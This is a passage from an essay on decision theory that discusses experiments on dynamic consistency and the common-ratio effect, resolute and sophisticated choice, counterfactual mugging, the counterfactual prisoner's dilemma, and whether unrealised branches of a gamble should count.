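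That review appears in *Are Bygones Bygones?* (Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer, 2010), which also reports a direct test of consequentialism. Subjects chose between £8 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of £14. One group faced this choice immediately. Before facing the choice, the other two groups had to select from eight squares on a screen, and they got nothing from the task if they hit a losing square. One of these groups picked one square when six were losing, and the other picked six squares when one was losing, so both had a 25 per cent chance of surviving. Each of the 377 subjects faced only one paid task, because further paid tasks would have added branches to the tree.

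| Before the choice | Subjects who reached it | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier risk | 48 | 56% |
| One earlier risk | 50 | 48% |
| Six earlier risks | 46 | 52% |

The differences are not statistically significant. Machina's theory predicts that people who show the common-ratio effect will be more willing to gamble after surviving a risk, because they still count the branch on which they would have received nothing. Psychological research on mood suggests instead that people who have just been lucky become more cautious. The two effects could have cancelled each other out, but only four of the 144 people who made the choice mentioned the past when explaining it.

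The groups were small, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of an earlier risk on the share who gamble runs from a fall of about 23 percentage points to a rise of about 11. The rise that Machina's theory predicts is probably much larger. In a hypothetical question afterwards, 53 per cent of subjects preferred an 80 per cent chance of £12 to a certain £8, while 88 per cent preferred a 4 per cent chance of £12 to a 5 per cent chance of £8. If people had evaluated the paid task as a whole, the share choosing the gamble should have risen by roughly the difference, 35 points.

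Contestants on the television show *Deal or No Deal* seem to take different risks depending on their earlier luck. But lucky and unlucky contestants face different prizes and offers, so their behaviour does not show that the past itself affects their choices.

People may also value a two-stage gamble differently from its one-stage equivalent, which violates Reduction. An experimenter who infers a person's plan from a one-stage choice could mistake this for dynamic inconsistency. *When Allais meets Ulysses* tests Reduction, dynamic consistency and consequentialism in the same subjects, and finds that the size of the probabilities plays an important role in violations of Reduction.

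Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2025), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, re-examined 14,909 observations from 39 articles and found that the effect depends systematically on how researchers design and run their experiments. A dynamic experiment is therefore much more informative if the researchers check that their own subjects show the effect, as Cubitt and colleagues did in 2010. Subjects who don't show it may keep their plans simply because they have no conflict to resolve.

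### Naive, resolute and sophisticated subjects

When the subjects in Rotterdam made their plans, they did not know that they would have a second choice. Their reversals therefore cannot show whether they would have foreseen a change of mind and planned around it.

Hey and Lotito (2007), in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, tested this by giving 50 students in York 12 decision trees each. In one type of tree, the student could take a slightly improved version of the 25 per cent chance of £30, or continue and have a 25 per cent chance of reaching the choice between £30 and an 80 per cent chance of £50. Of the students who showed the common-ratio effect, naive ones would continue but then choose the £30, which gives them overall only the original 25 per cent chance of £30. Sophisticated ones would take the improved version immediately, and resolute ones would continue and gamble on the £50.

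Students also bid for the right to play each tree in an auction where the highest bidder paid the second-highest bid. These bids are further evidence of what students expected to do. Naive and resolute students should both value the tree as a 20 per cent chance of £50, while sophisticated students should value it as the slightly improved chance of £30.

Hey and Lotito used both the choices and the bids to estimate each student's type. They found that most were naive or resolute, with slightly more naive, and that very few were sophisticated. The classification is uncertain because people often answer inconsistently. Hey and Lotito note that people change roughly 25 to 35 per cent of their answers when asked the same question twice. The classification is also meaningful only for students who depart from expected utility, since the three types otherwise behave alike.

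*Dynamic Decision Making under Ambiguity* (2021) reaches almost the opposite conclusion for unknown probabilities. Among subjects who were not ambiguity-neutral, most were sophisticated and very few were resolute. People may plan differently when they do not know the probabilities, but other differences between the experiments could also explain the results. Both studies found that some people are sophisticated, but how common this is remains unclear.

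### From how people choose to how they ought to choose

These results give economists who want to predict behaviour good reason to model ambiguity-averse people as ignoring unrealised branches and sometimes abandoning their plans. Bleichrodt and colleagues recommend giving up dynamic consistency in such models, but only "from a descriptive point of view". Cubitt and colleagues likewise state that their 2010 study concerns whether people satisfy consequentialism, not whether they should.

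How often people violate a principle is weak evidence about whether the principle is right. More than a quarter of the Rotterdam subjects planned to bet on red in both cases, even though another plan was certain to give them an extra winning card. This is no reason to think that a smaller chance of the same prize is better. If most people ignore unrealised branches, they may have a good reason, or they may find it easier to consider only the options still available.

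Experiments can still bear indirectly on the normative question. If nobody could carry out a plan after coming to prefer something else, resolute choice would be useless advice for people. Hey and Lotito's finding that some students were resolute suggests that some people can. However, a student who gambles as planned may do so out of inertia, or because the plan has changed what they want.

Siniscalchi's defence of ambiguity aversion depends on whether people still accept their preferences after careful thought. To test this, researchers would need to show subjects that their plans and later choices conflict, explain the arguments on both sides, and let them revise their answers. Neither Dominiak and colleagues nor Bleichrodt and colleagues did this. In the Mannheim experiment, people who satisfied both principles lost less confidence than the others once the questions involved new information.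 The others may have sensed a conflict, or they may have found the questions harder.

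## Whether unrealised branches should count

Most people in these experiments ignored what would have happened on branches they knew were lost. Their behaviour doesn't settle whether they were right to do so. Counterfactual mugging is a good first case because the only reason to pay comes from the lost branch. The agent has seen a coin land tails, and Omega asks it for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it is an agent that pays on tails.

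### Looking only ahead

People who would refuse to pay point out that a choice can affect only what is still possible. The coin has landed tails, nobody will ever hand over the $10,000, and paying leaves the agent $100 poorer. They accept that an agent with a policy of refusing would have lost the prize on heads, but they deny that this matters to a decision made on tails. Pointing to the size of the prize therefore doesn't answer them.

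They also deny that the agent should do what it would have promised. It would have bound itself before the toss if it could, but it didn't, and in the original story it never had the chance. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that acts as though it had committed itself to taking one box finds $1 million inside, but here an agent that acts as though it had committed itself to paying Omega gets nothing for it.

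On this view, wishing to have been a certain kind of agent is no reason to act like one now. The philosopher David Gauthier held that a disposition is rational if an agent can expect to do at least as well with it as with any other. A critic can agree that the disposition to pay is good to have and still deny that each act it leads to is rational. A reputation for a violent temper may protect a shopkeeper from thieves, but it doesn't follow that he should start a fight over a stolen apple. Defenders of paying can reply that the shopkeeper might keep his reputation without the fight, but an agent facing a perfect predictor cannot have the disposition to pay and then refuse.

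Higher stakes make refusal more tempting. Suppose Omega asks for the agent's hand on tails, and would have saved the agent's life on heads if the agent were willing to give up the hand. The argument from the prior is the same as before, but some people who would pay $100 may hesitate to give up a hand. Perhaps paying Omega seems attractive partly because consistency requires losing only $100.

Brian Weatherson's Single Choice Principle applies to problems where the agent has only one real choice. Under the principle, if it is rational to decide in advance to do X on reaching a certain point, then X must be the rational thing to do there. It rests on the idea that "What should I do if p turns out to be true?" and "p is true, so what should I do?" are the same question.

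The rank-dependent agent with a 60 per cent chance of an outright prize violates this principle because it planned to gamble at its only choice and then preferred the sure 3,000. Weatherson argues that an agent following Buchak's theory can satisfy the principle only if it weights probabilities linearly, which makes it an expected-utility maximiser.

The principle requires the agent's earlier and later answers to match, but an updateless agent meets that requirement by planning to pay Omega and then paying. To use the principle against paying, a critic must also claim that one should plan for tails by imagining that tails has already happened and choosing as one would then. People who evaluate whole gambles reject this claim because they think the earlier question is about a gamble that includes heads, while the later one is about only part of that gamble. Weatherson accepts that violating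 the principle need not lead to a sure loss, so the charge is only that the agent contradicts itself.

Weatherson's principle is restricted to one choice, which protects it from some counterexamples. Schwarz considers the broader idea that an agent can rationally carry out any plan it could rationally choose. In his problem case, a causal agent makes two choices, first of a box and then of a bet, so the case does not affect Weatherson's principle.

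### The view from before the toss

Defenders of paying begin with an agent that is choosing a rule for its future decisions. By its present estimates, it will do better if it adopts a rule under which it pays. Once it has done so, it has no reason to reconsider when Omega asks for the money, because it then ranks paying highest.

The agent could instead ask which rule will recommend the best act by the standards it will hold when it acts. An evidential decision theorist who asked this would choose evidential decision theory again. But almost any rule could pass a test based on its own standards, so this result does little to support the theory.

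This argument is much stronger for future offers than for one the agent has already received. A critic can resolve to pay in every later game and still refuse now, since a rule adopted after tails has no expected benefit from this toss. Some defenders concede that an agent may refuse a few times before it learns to pay, and that only endless refusal is clearly a mistake. This is a large concession, because the original puzzle concerns a single offer to an agent that has had no chance to prepare.

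Another argument for paying is that payers do better on average. If a thousand agents meet Omega and the coin lands heads for half of them, they gain an average of $4,950 each if they are all payers and nothing if they all refuse. Among the 500 who see tails, however, payers lose $100 each and refusers lose nothing. The higher average gives an agent who sees tails a reason to pay only if winnings on heads matter to it, so the average cannot settle whether unrealised branches should count.

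*Coherent Care* rejects the attempt to reconcile updateless and updateful theories by saying that they answer different questions, one about the best policy and the other about the best act at a given point. It argues that an agent is essentially a collection of related decisions with a continuity of purpose, and that it is a mistake to treat a decision problem as just one decision point. This explains why a conflict between a plan and a later act should trouble an agent. But a critic can reply that wanting as much money as possible at every point is also a continuity of purpose, and that the agent who refuses on tails still wants this.

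Some people defend paying by questioning whether the heads branch is really unrealised. Omega may predict the agent by simulating it, so an agent that seems to see tails might be inside a simulation that Omega is running after heads. Let s be the probability of this, and assume that a simulated agent cares about the money its original will receive. Paying is then worth 10,000s − 100(1 − s), which is positive if s is above about 1 per cent. An agent that accepts this reasoning pays because it thinks the coin may actually have landed heads, so the argument does not support counting branches that certainly did not occur. It also fails if Omega predicts the agent without simulating it.

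An agent could also give an unrealised branch partial weight. If, after tails, it counted heads at a tenth of the weight it gives tails, it would pay Omega when the prize was $10,000, since a tenth of that is $1,000. But partial weight doesn't fully restore consistency. With a prize of $500, the agent would plan before the toss to pay, because the two sides count equally then. After tails, the prize would count for only $50, and the agent would refuse.

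### The mother's coin

In Machina's example, a mother with one indivisible treat tosses a coin to decide whether Abigail or Benjamin gets it. Abigail wins, and Benjamin asks for another toss. Most people think the mother should refuse, although she still prefers tossing a coin to simply handing over the treat.

Bradley and Stefánsson explain this by suggesting that a chance of a good can benefit someone even if they don't get it, and that each further increase in the chance is worth less than the one before. If so, two children who each have an even chance are better off, taken together, than they would be if one were certain to get the good and the other had no chance.

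To put numbers on this, let a chance p of the treat be worth √p to either child.

| What the mother does | Abigail's chance | Benjamin's chance | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives Abigail the treat without a toss | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Tosses once and accepts the result | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.41 |
| Tosses again if the first toss favours Abigail | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1.37 |

If the mother considers only what can still happen after the coin lands heads, she compares the first two rows and tosses again. If she also counts the tails branch, she compares the last two rows and gives the treat to Abigail.

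A second toss is unfair because Benjamin would have received the treat if the first toss had landed tails. If the mother would have tossed again after tails too, each child would still have had an even chance. To tell whether a second toss is fair, she therefore has to consider what she would have done on the branch that did not occur.

Another possible explanation is that Abigail owns the treat once the coin has landed, so Benjamin no longer has any claim to it. Bradley and Stefánsson think this is compatible with their own account, but ownership is a present fact, so a mother who looks only ahead can still consider it. If ownership is the whole explanation, the example gives her no reason to count the unrealised branch.

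Bradley and Stefánsson also discuss a case with a third person and a small cost. In the family version, the mother can give the whole treat to a third child, Clara, or toss a coin between Abigail and Benjamin, with the winner getting a slightly smaller treat. She prefers the toss because it is fairer. But once the coin has landed, she could avoid the waste by giving the whole treat to Clara. If she would do that after either result, the toss gives Abigail and Benjamin no real chance, and if she foresees this, she has no reason to toss.

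They think this conclusion is too pessimistic, because people often use coins to treat one another fairly. The toss benefits both children by giving each a chance, and the mother would destroy that benefit if she then gave the treat to Clara. If she foresees that she will still care about that benefit after the toss, she can plan to toss the coin and expect to accept the result. They call this an instance of Wlodek Rabinowicz's "wise choice", which combines a sophisticated agent's foresight with a resolute agent's commitment.

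The mother may not be able to destroy a chance after the coin has landed. If she would have given Clara the treat whatever happened, Abigail and Benjamin never had a chance. But if she is normally reliable and gives in to temptation only this once, arguably both had a real chance and she has wronged the winner. She would still have a reason to keep her word, but that reason would be what she owes the winner, not the loser's past chance.

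### Where the appeal to fairness stops

Bradley and Stefánsson also defend people who are averse to ambiguity or risk, but they do not ask the agent to count lost branches there. If yellow pays 1 in Ellsberg's urn, a bet on black has a known 2/3 chance of winning before the announcement. After "not yellow", that chance could be anything from 0 to 2/3. An agent that planned to bet on black because it preferred known chances no longer has that reason, and to stick to the plan it would have to disregard a change it foresaw.

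They therefore think the agent should foresee the change and plan to bet on red. This violates Reduction, since the agent would bet on black if it had to choose once and for all before the draw. They take the same view of the Allais tree. Someone who wants to avoid ending up with nothing can still secure the million at the later choice, whatever the other 89 tickets would have paid, so they should plan to take the safe option in both versions.

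On their account, fairness is a reason to count a lost branch because a past chance was valuable to somebody. This reason does not apply to counterfactual mugging, where the agent cares only about money and the chance on heads benefits nobody else.

Machina's view is broader because it also covers risks that involve only the agent. In a passage quoted in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability*, he writes that a risk an agent has borne is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", but he does not accept that it is irrelevant. If an option's worth really lies in the whole gamble, an agent that learns how part of the gamble turned out still has reason to care about the branches that did not occur.

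One difficulty is deciding where the whole gamble begins. Every choice follows a long history of risks that might have turned out differently, and an agent that counted all of them would need to know a great deal about its past even to decide whether to buy a lottery ticket. An expected-utility maximiser in an ordinary decision tree can ignore a lost branch without changing its choice. Rachael Briggs has objected that agents who follow Buchak's theory lose a valuable tool for simplifying decisions. Buchak maintains that such agents are rational, but accepts that the objections of Briggs and Pettigrew highlight some drawbacks of the theory.

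### Who can exploit a reversal

To profit from the urn agent by selling it two swaps, the broker needed to know how the agent would rank its options at each point, and he needed the agent to be naive. He didn't need to know what was in the urn.

Foresight makes the agent vulnerable to a different offer. Suppose someone offers, for a fee of 0.1, a contract that binds the agent to bet on black. The sophisticated agent expects to bet on red otherwise, so it compares 2/3 − 0.1, or about 0.57, with 1/3 and buys the contract. Whatever the colour of the ball, it ends up 0.1 worse off than if it had bet on black without the contract.

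| Agent | Broker who offers two swaps | Seller of a binding contract |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Buys both and is sure to lose | Declines, because it expects to keep to its plan |
| Sophisticated | Declines the first | Buys, and pays for something it could have done for free |
| Resolute, or counts the lost payoff | Buys one and keeps black | Declines, because it will keep to its plan |

The same seller could profit from expected-utility maximisers in counterfactual mugging if he reached them before the toss. A sophisticated agent that expects to refuse to pay after tails would buy a contract forcing it to pay, at any price below $4,950. With a fee of $10, it would get $9,990 on heads and lose $110 on tails. An agent that paid when asked, without a contract, would get $10,000 on heads and lose $100 on tails. In the original story, however, the agent hears of the game only after tails, when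 nobody can sell it such a contract.

Some philosophers deny that these purchases show irrationality. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne have argued that rational agents who cannot bind themselves can be exploited in certain situations, and that this inability is not a failure of rationality. On that view, an agent who pays the fee is buying a useful way to bind herself.

If agents can manage to be resolute, they don't need to count unrealised branches to stay consistent. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) quotes McClennen's description of resolute choice as "a cooperative arrangement between his present self and his relevant future selves", and considers its psychological feasibility a fundamental problem. Sophisticated choice is more credible because no later self has to act against its own ranking. The paper proposes the more modest goal of avoiding dominated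 strategies, meaning those for which another feasible strategy does at least as well whatever happens and better in some case.

### What a sure loss proves about preferences

In *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability*, Thoma argues from the case of Frieda, a sophisticated agent with the usual Allais preferences. In the Allais tree where the other 89 tickets pay nothing, Frieda would choose the risky option at the outset but take the certain million once she reached the later choice. She therefore pays a small fee to bind herself to the risky option. Whichever ticket comes up, she would have been better off taking the risky option without paying the fee.

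This seems to give Frieda a good reason to adopt separable preferences, but whether it does depends on which of her attitudes define her ends. Instrumental rationality concerns how to serve an agent's ends, so it gives no grounds for criticising the ends themselves.

Frieda may care about gambles for their own sake. If the gambles open to her now define her ends, she serves those ends by taking the certain million when she reaches the choice. If the original gambles still define her ends, as Machina's remark suggests, she serves them by taking the risk. Each way of defining her ends supports only one of the requirements in Hammond's theorem, so she has no instrumental reason to change her preferences to satisfy both.

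If attitudes to gambles are ends in themselves, even a sure loss may be acceptable. Someone with a strong enough desire for certainty could prefer a fixed payment to a gamble that pays more in every outcome, because only the fixed payment lets them know in advance what they will get. Criticising Frieda for her fee therefore assumes that she ultimately cares only about outcomes.

On that assumption, however, she has considerable freedom in how she takes risks. Thoma imagines a Cookie Monster that cares only about how many cookies it eats and can either keep 40 or toss a coin for 100. Either choice seems a reasonable way to pursue cookies. If this freedom extends to Frieda, she need not always choose the gamble she prefers. She can decline the contract and then either take the risk, against her later preference, or take the million, against her earlier one. Either way she avoids the loss, and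 her preferences remain non-separable.

Teddy Seidenfeld defends Frieda by arguing that the free version of the risky plan is not really available to her, since she knows she would not carry it out. Thoma replies that it is unavailable only because Frieda insists on following her current ranking at every point. She need not do that if only outcomes matter.

Thoma's solution makes preferences among gambles a less important guide to action, because Frieda must sometimes set such a preference aside to avoid a loss. But it shows that the sure-loss argument cannot establish that everyone should have separable preferences. The argument also doesn't establish that Frieda must count lost branches, since she can avoid the fee and then take the million.

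The complaint is even weaker when an agent's tastes change. If Frieda knew she would give in to temptation later, she could avoid paying for a commitment only by freely acting against what she most wanted when the temptation came. The permissive view of gambles would not help her, because her desires about outcomes would have changed.

### The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma

An agent that ignores unrealised branches can do worse in every outcome even if nobody trades with it. In the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, Omega tosses a coin, tells the agent the result and asks for $100, whichever way the coin landed. Omega then gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

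| Policy | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Pay only on heads | −100 | 10,000 |
| Pay only on tails | 10,000 | −100 |
| Never pay | 0 | 0 |

An agent that has seen heads may treat what it would have done on tails as fixed. Paying would then leave it $100 poorer regardless of what it would have done on tails, so it refuses. It reasons the same way after seeing tails, so it gets nothing in either case. An updateless agent always pays and gets $9,900 in either case.

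The game combines two counterfactual muggings. Paying on heads costs the agent $100 if the coin lands heads and earns it $10,000 if the coin lands tails, and paying on tails does the reverse. Under the prior, each decision to pay adds $4,950 to expected utility, whatever the agent does on the other outcome.

In ordinary counterfactual mugging, someone who refuses to pay can say that the payers' gains all lie on a branch that did not happen. They cannot say that in this example, because always paying leads to a better result on the branch that did happen. An agent can therefore sometimes gain on its own branch by taking into account what it would do on another.

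It does not follow that an agent should care about what happens on an unrealised branch. An agent might pay because its choice on heads is closely linked to what it would have chosen on tails. If it uses the same procedure in both cases, deciding to pay is good evidence that it would have paid on tails, and so that Omega will give it $10,000. Paying is worthwhile on these grounds if it raises the probability that the agent would have paid on tails by more than one percentage point. The agent receives the whole benefit on the actual branch, as it does when it cooperates with its twin in a prisoner's dilemma.

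This reason does not apply in counterfactual mugging, where an agent that pays on tails receives no prize. An agent can therefore consistently pay in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma and refuse in counterfactual mugging. Such an agent treats lost branches as evidence about what it will actually receive, but gives no value to the payoffs on them.

Defenders of updateless choice can make the link between the two decisions less obvious by having Omega ask for $100 on heads and $200 on tails. Always paying yields $9,900 on heads and $9,800 on tails, which is still better than getting nothing by never paying. But an agent might be willing to pay $100 and not $200, so it can no longer rely on the symmetry of the two situations. Comparing whole policies still easily gives the right answer. An agent that relies on the link has to estimate its strength, which on tails must now exceed two percentage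 points for paying to be worthwhile. This is a practical advantage of choosing whole policies, but it doesn't show that an agent should accept a loss for the sake of a branch that brings it nothing.

### When consistency is worth having

These arguments treat a conflict between the earlier and later self as a problem to solve. That is less convincing for bounded agents, which cannot work out everything that follows from what they know and so revise their models. A navigator might plan a route from a rough estimate of the current and then work out a better estimate from the same charts. If she kept to the old route, she would be consistent but would still be relying on the worse estimate.

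Another objection to the consistency requirement in infra-Bayesianism is that the earlier self has no special authority. An agent may care a great deal before a coin toss about what it will do on heads, then be indifferent once it sees heads. The conflict alone does not show whether the earlier or the later attitude is wrong.

Kosoy replied that one could say the same about Bayes' rule. Priors are subjective, so one can also ask why an agent's present beliefs should be related to its past beliefs as the rule requires. She sees consistency as describing how later agents should behave if an earlier one can make them act optimally from its own point of view. She applies the same reasoning to learning algorithms, whose regret is measured from the prior.

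Her reply gives a designer a good reason to build a consistent agent, because the designer has to choose before the observations arrive and can enforce the choice. It gives a weaker reason to pay to someone who already faces Omega after tails and whom no one has bound to pay. That person can accept that a designer would have wanted an agent that pays, and still ask why they should decide from the designer's standpoint.

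Kosoy also accepts that an earlier self may have reason to trust a later self's reasoning more than its own. She gives the example of an agent that can learn from computational experiments as well as from observing the world. Its beliefs about the outside world, taken alone, may change in ways that the standard update rule does not allow, but they should still not move in a predictable direction. An agent that gives a claim a probability of 0.5 may expect a calculation to move it to 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability, but if it expected to end up at 0.9 either way, it should already have moved there. If the agent treats the results of its calculations as evidence, the standard rule applies again, and it can plan for those results as it would for any other observation.
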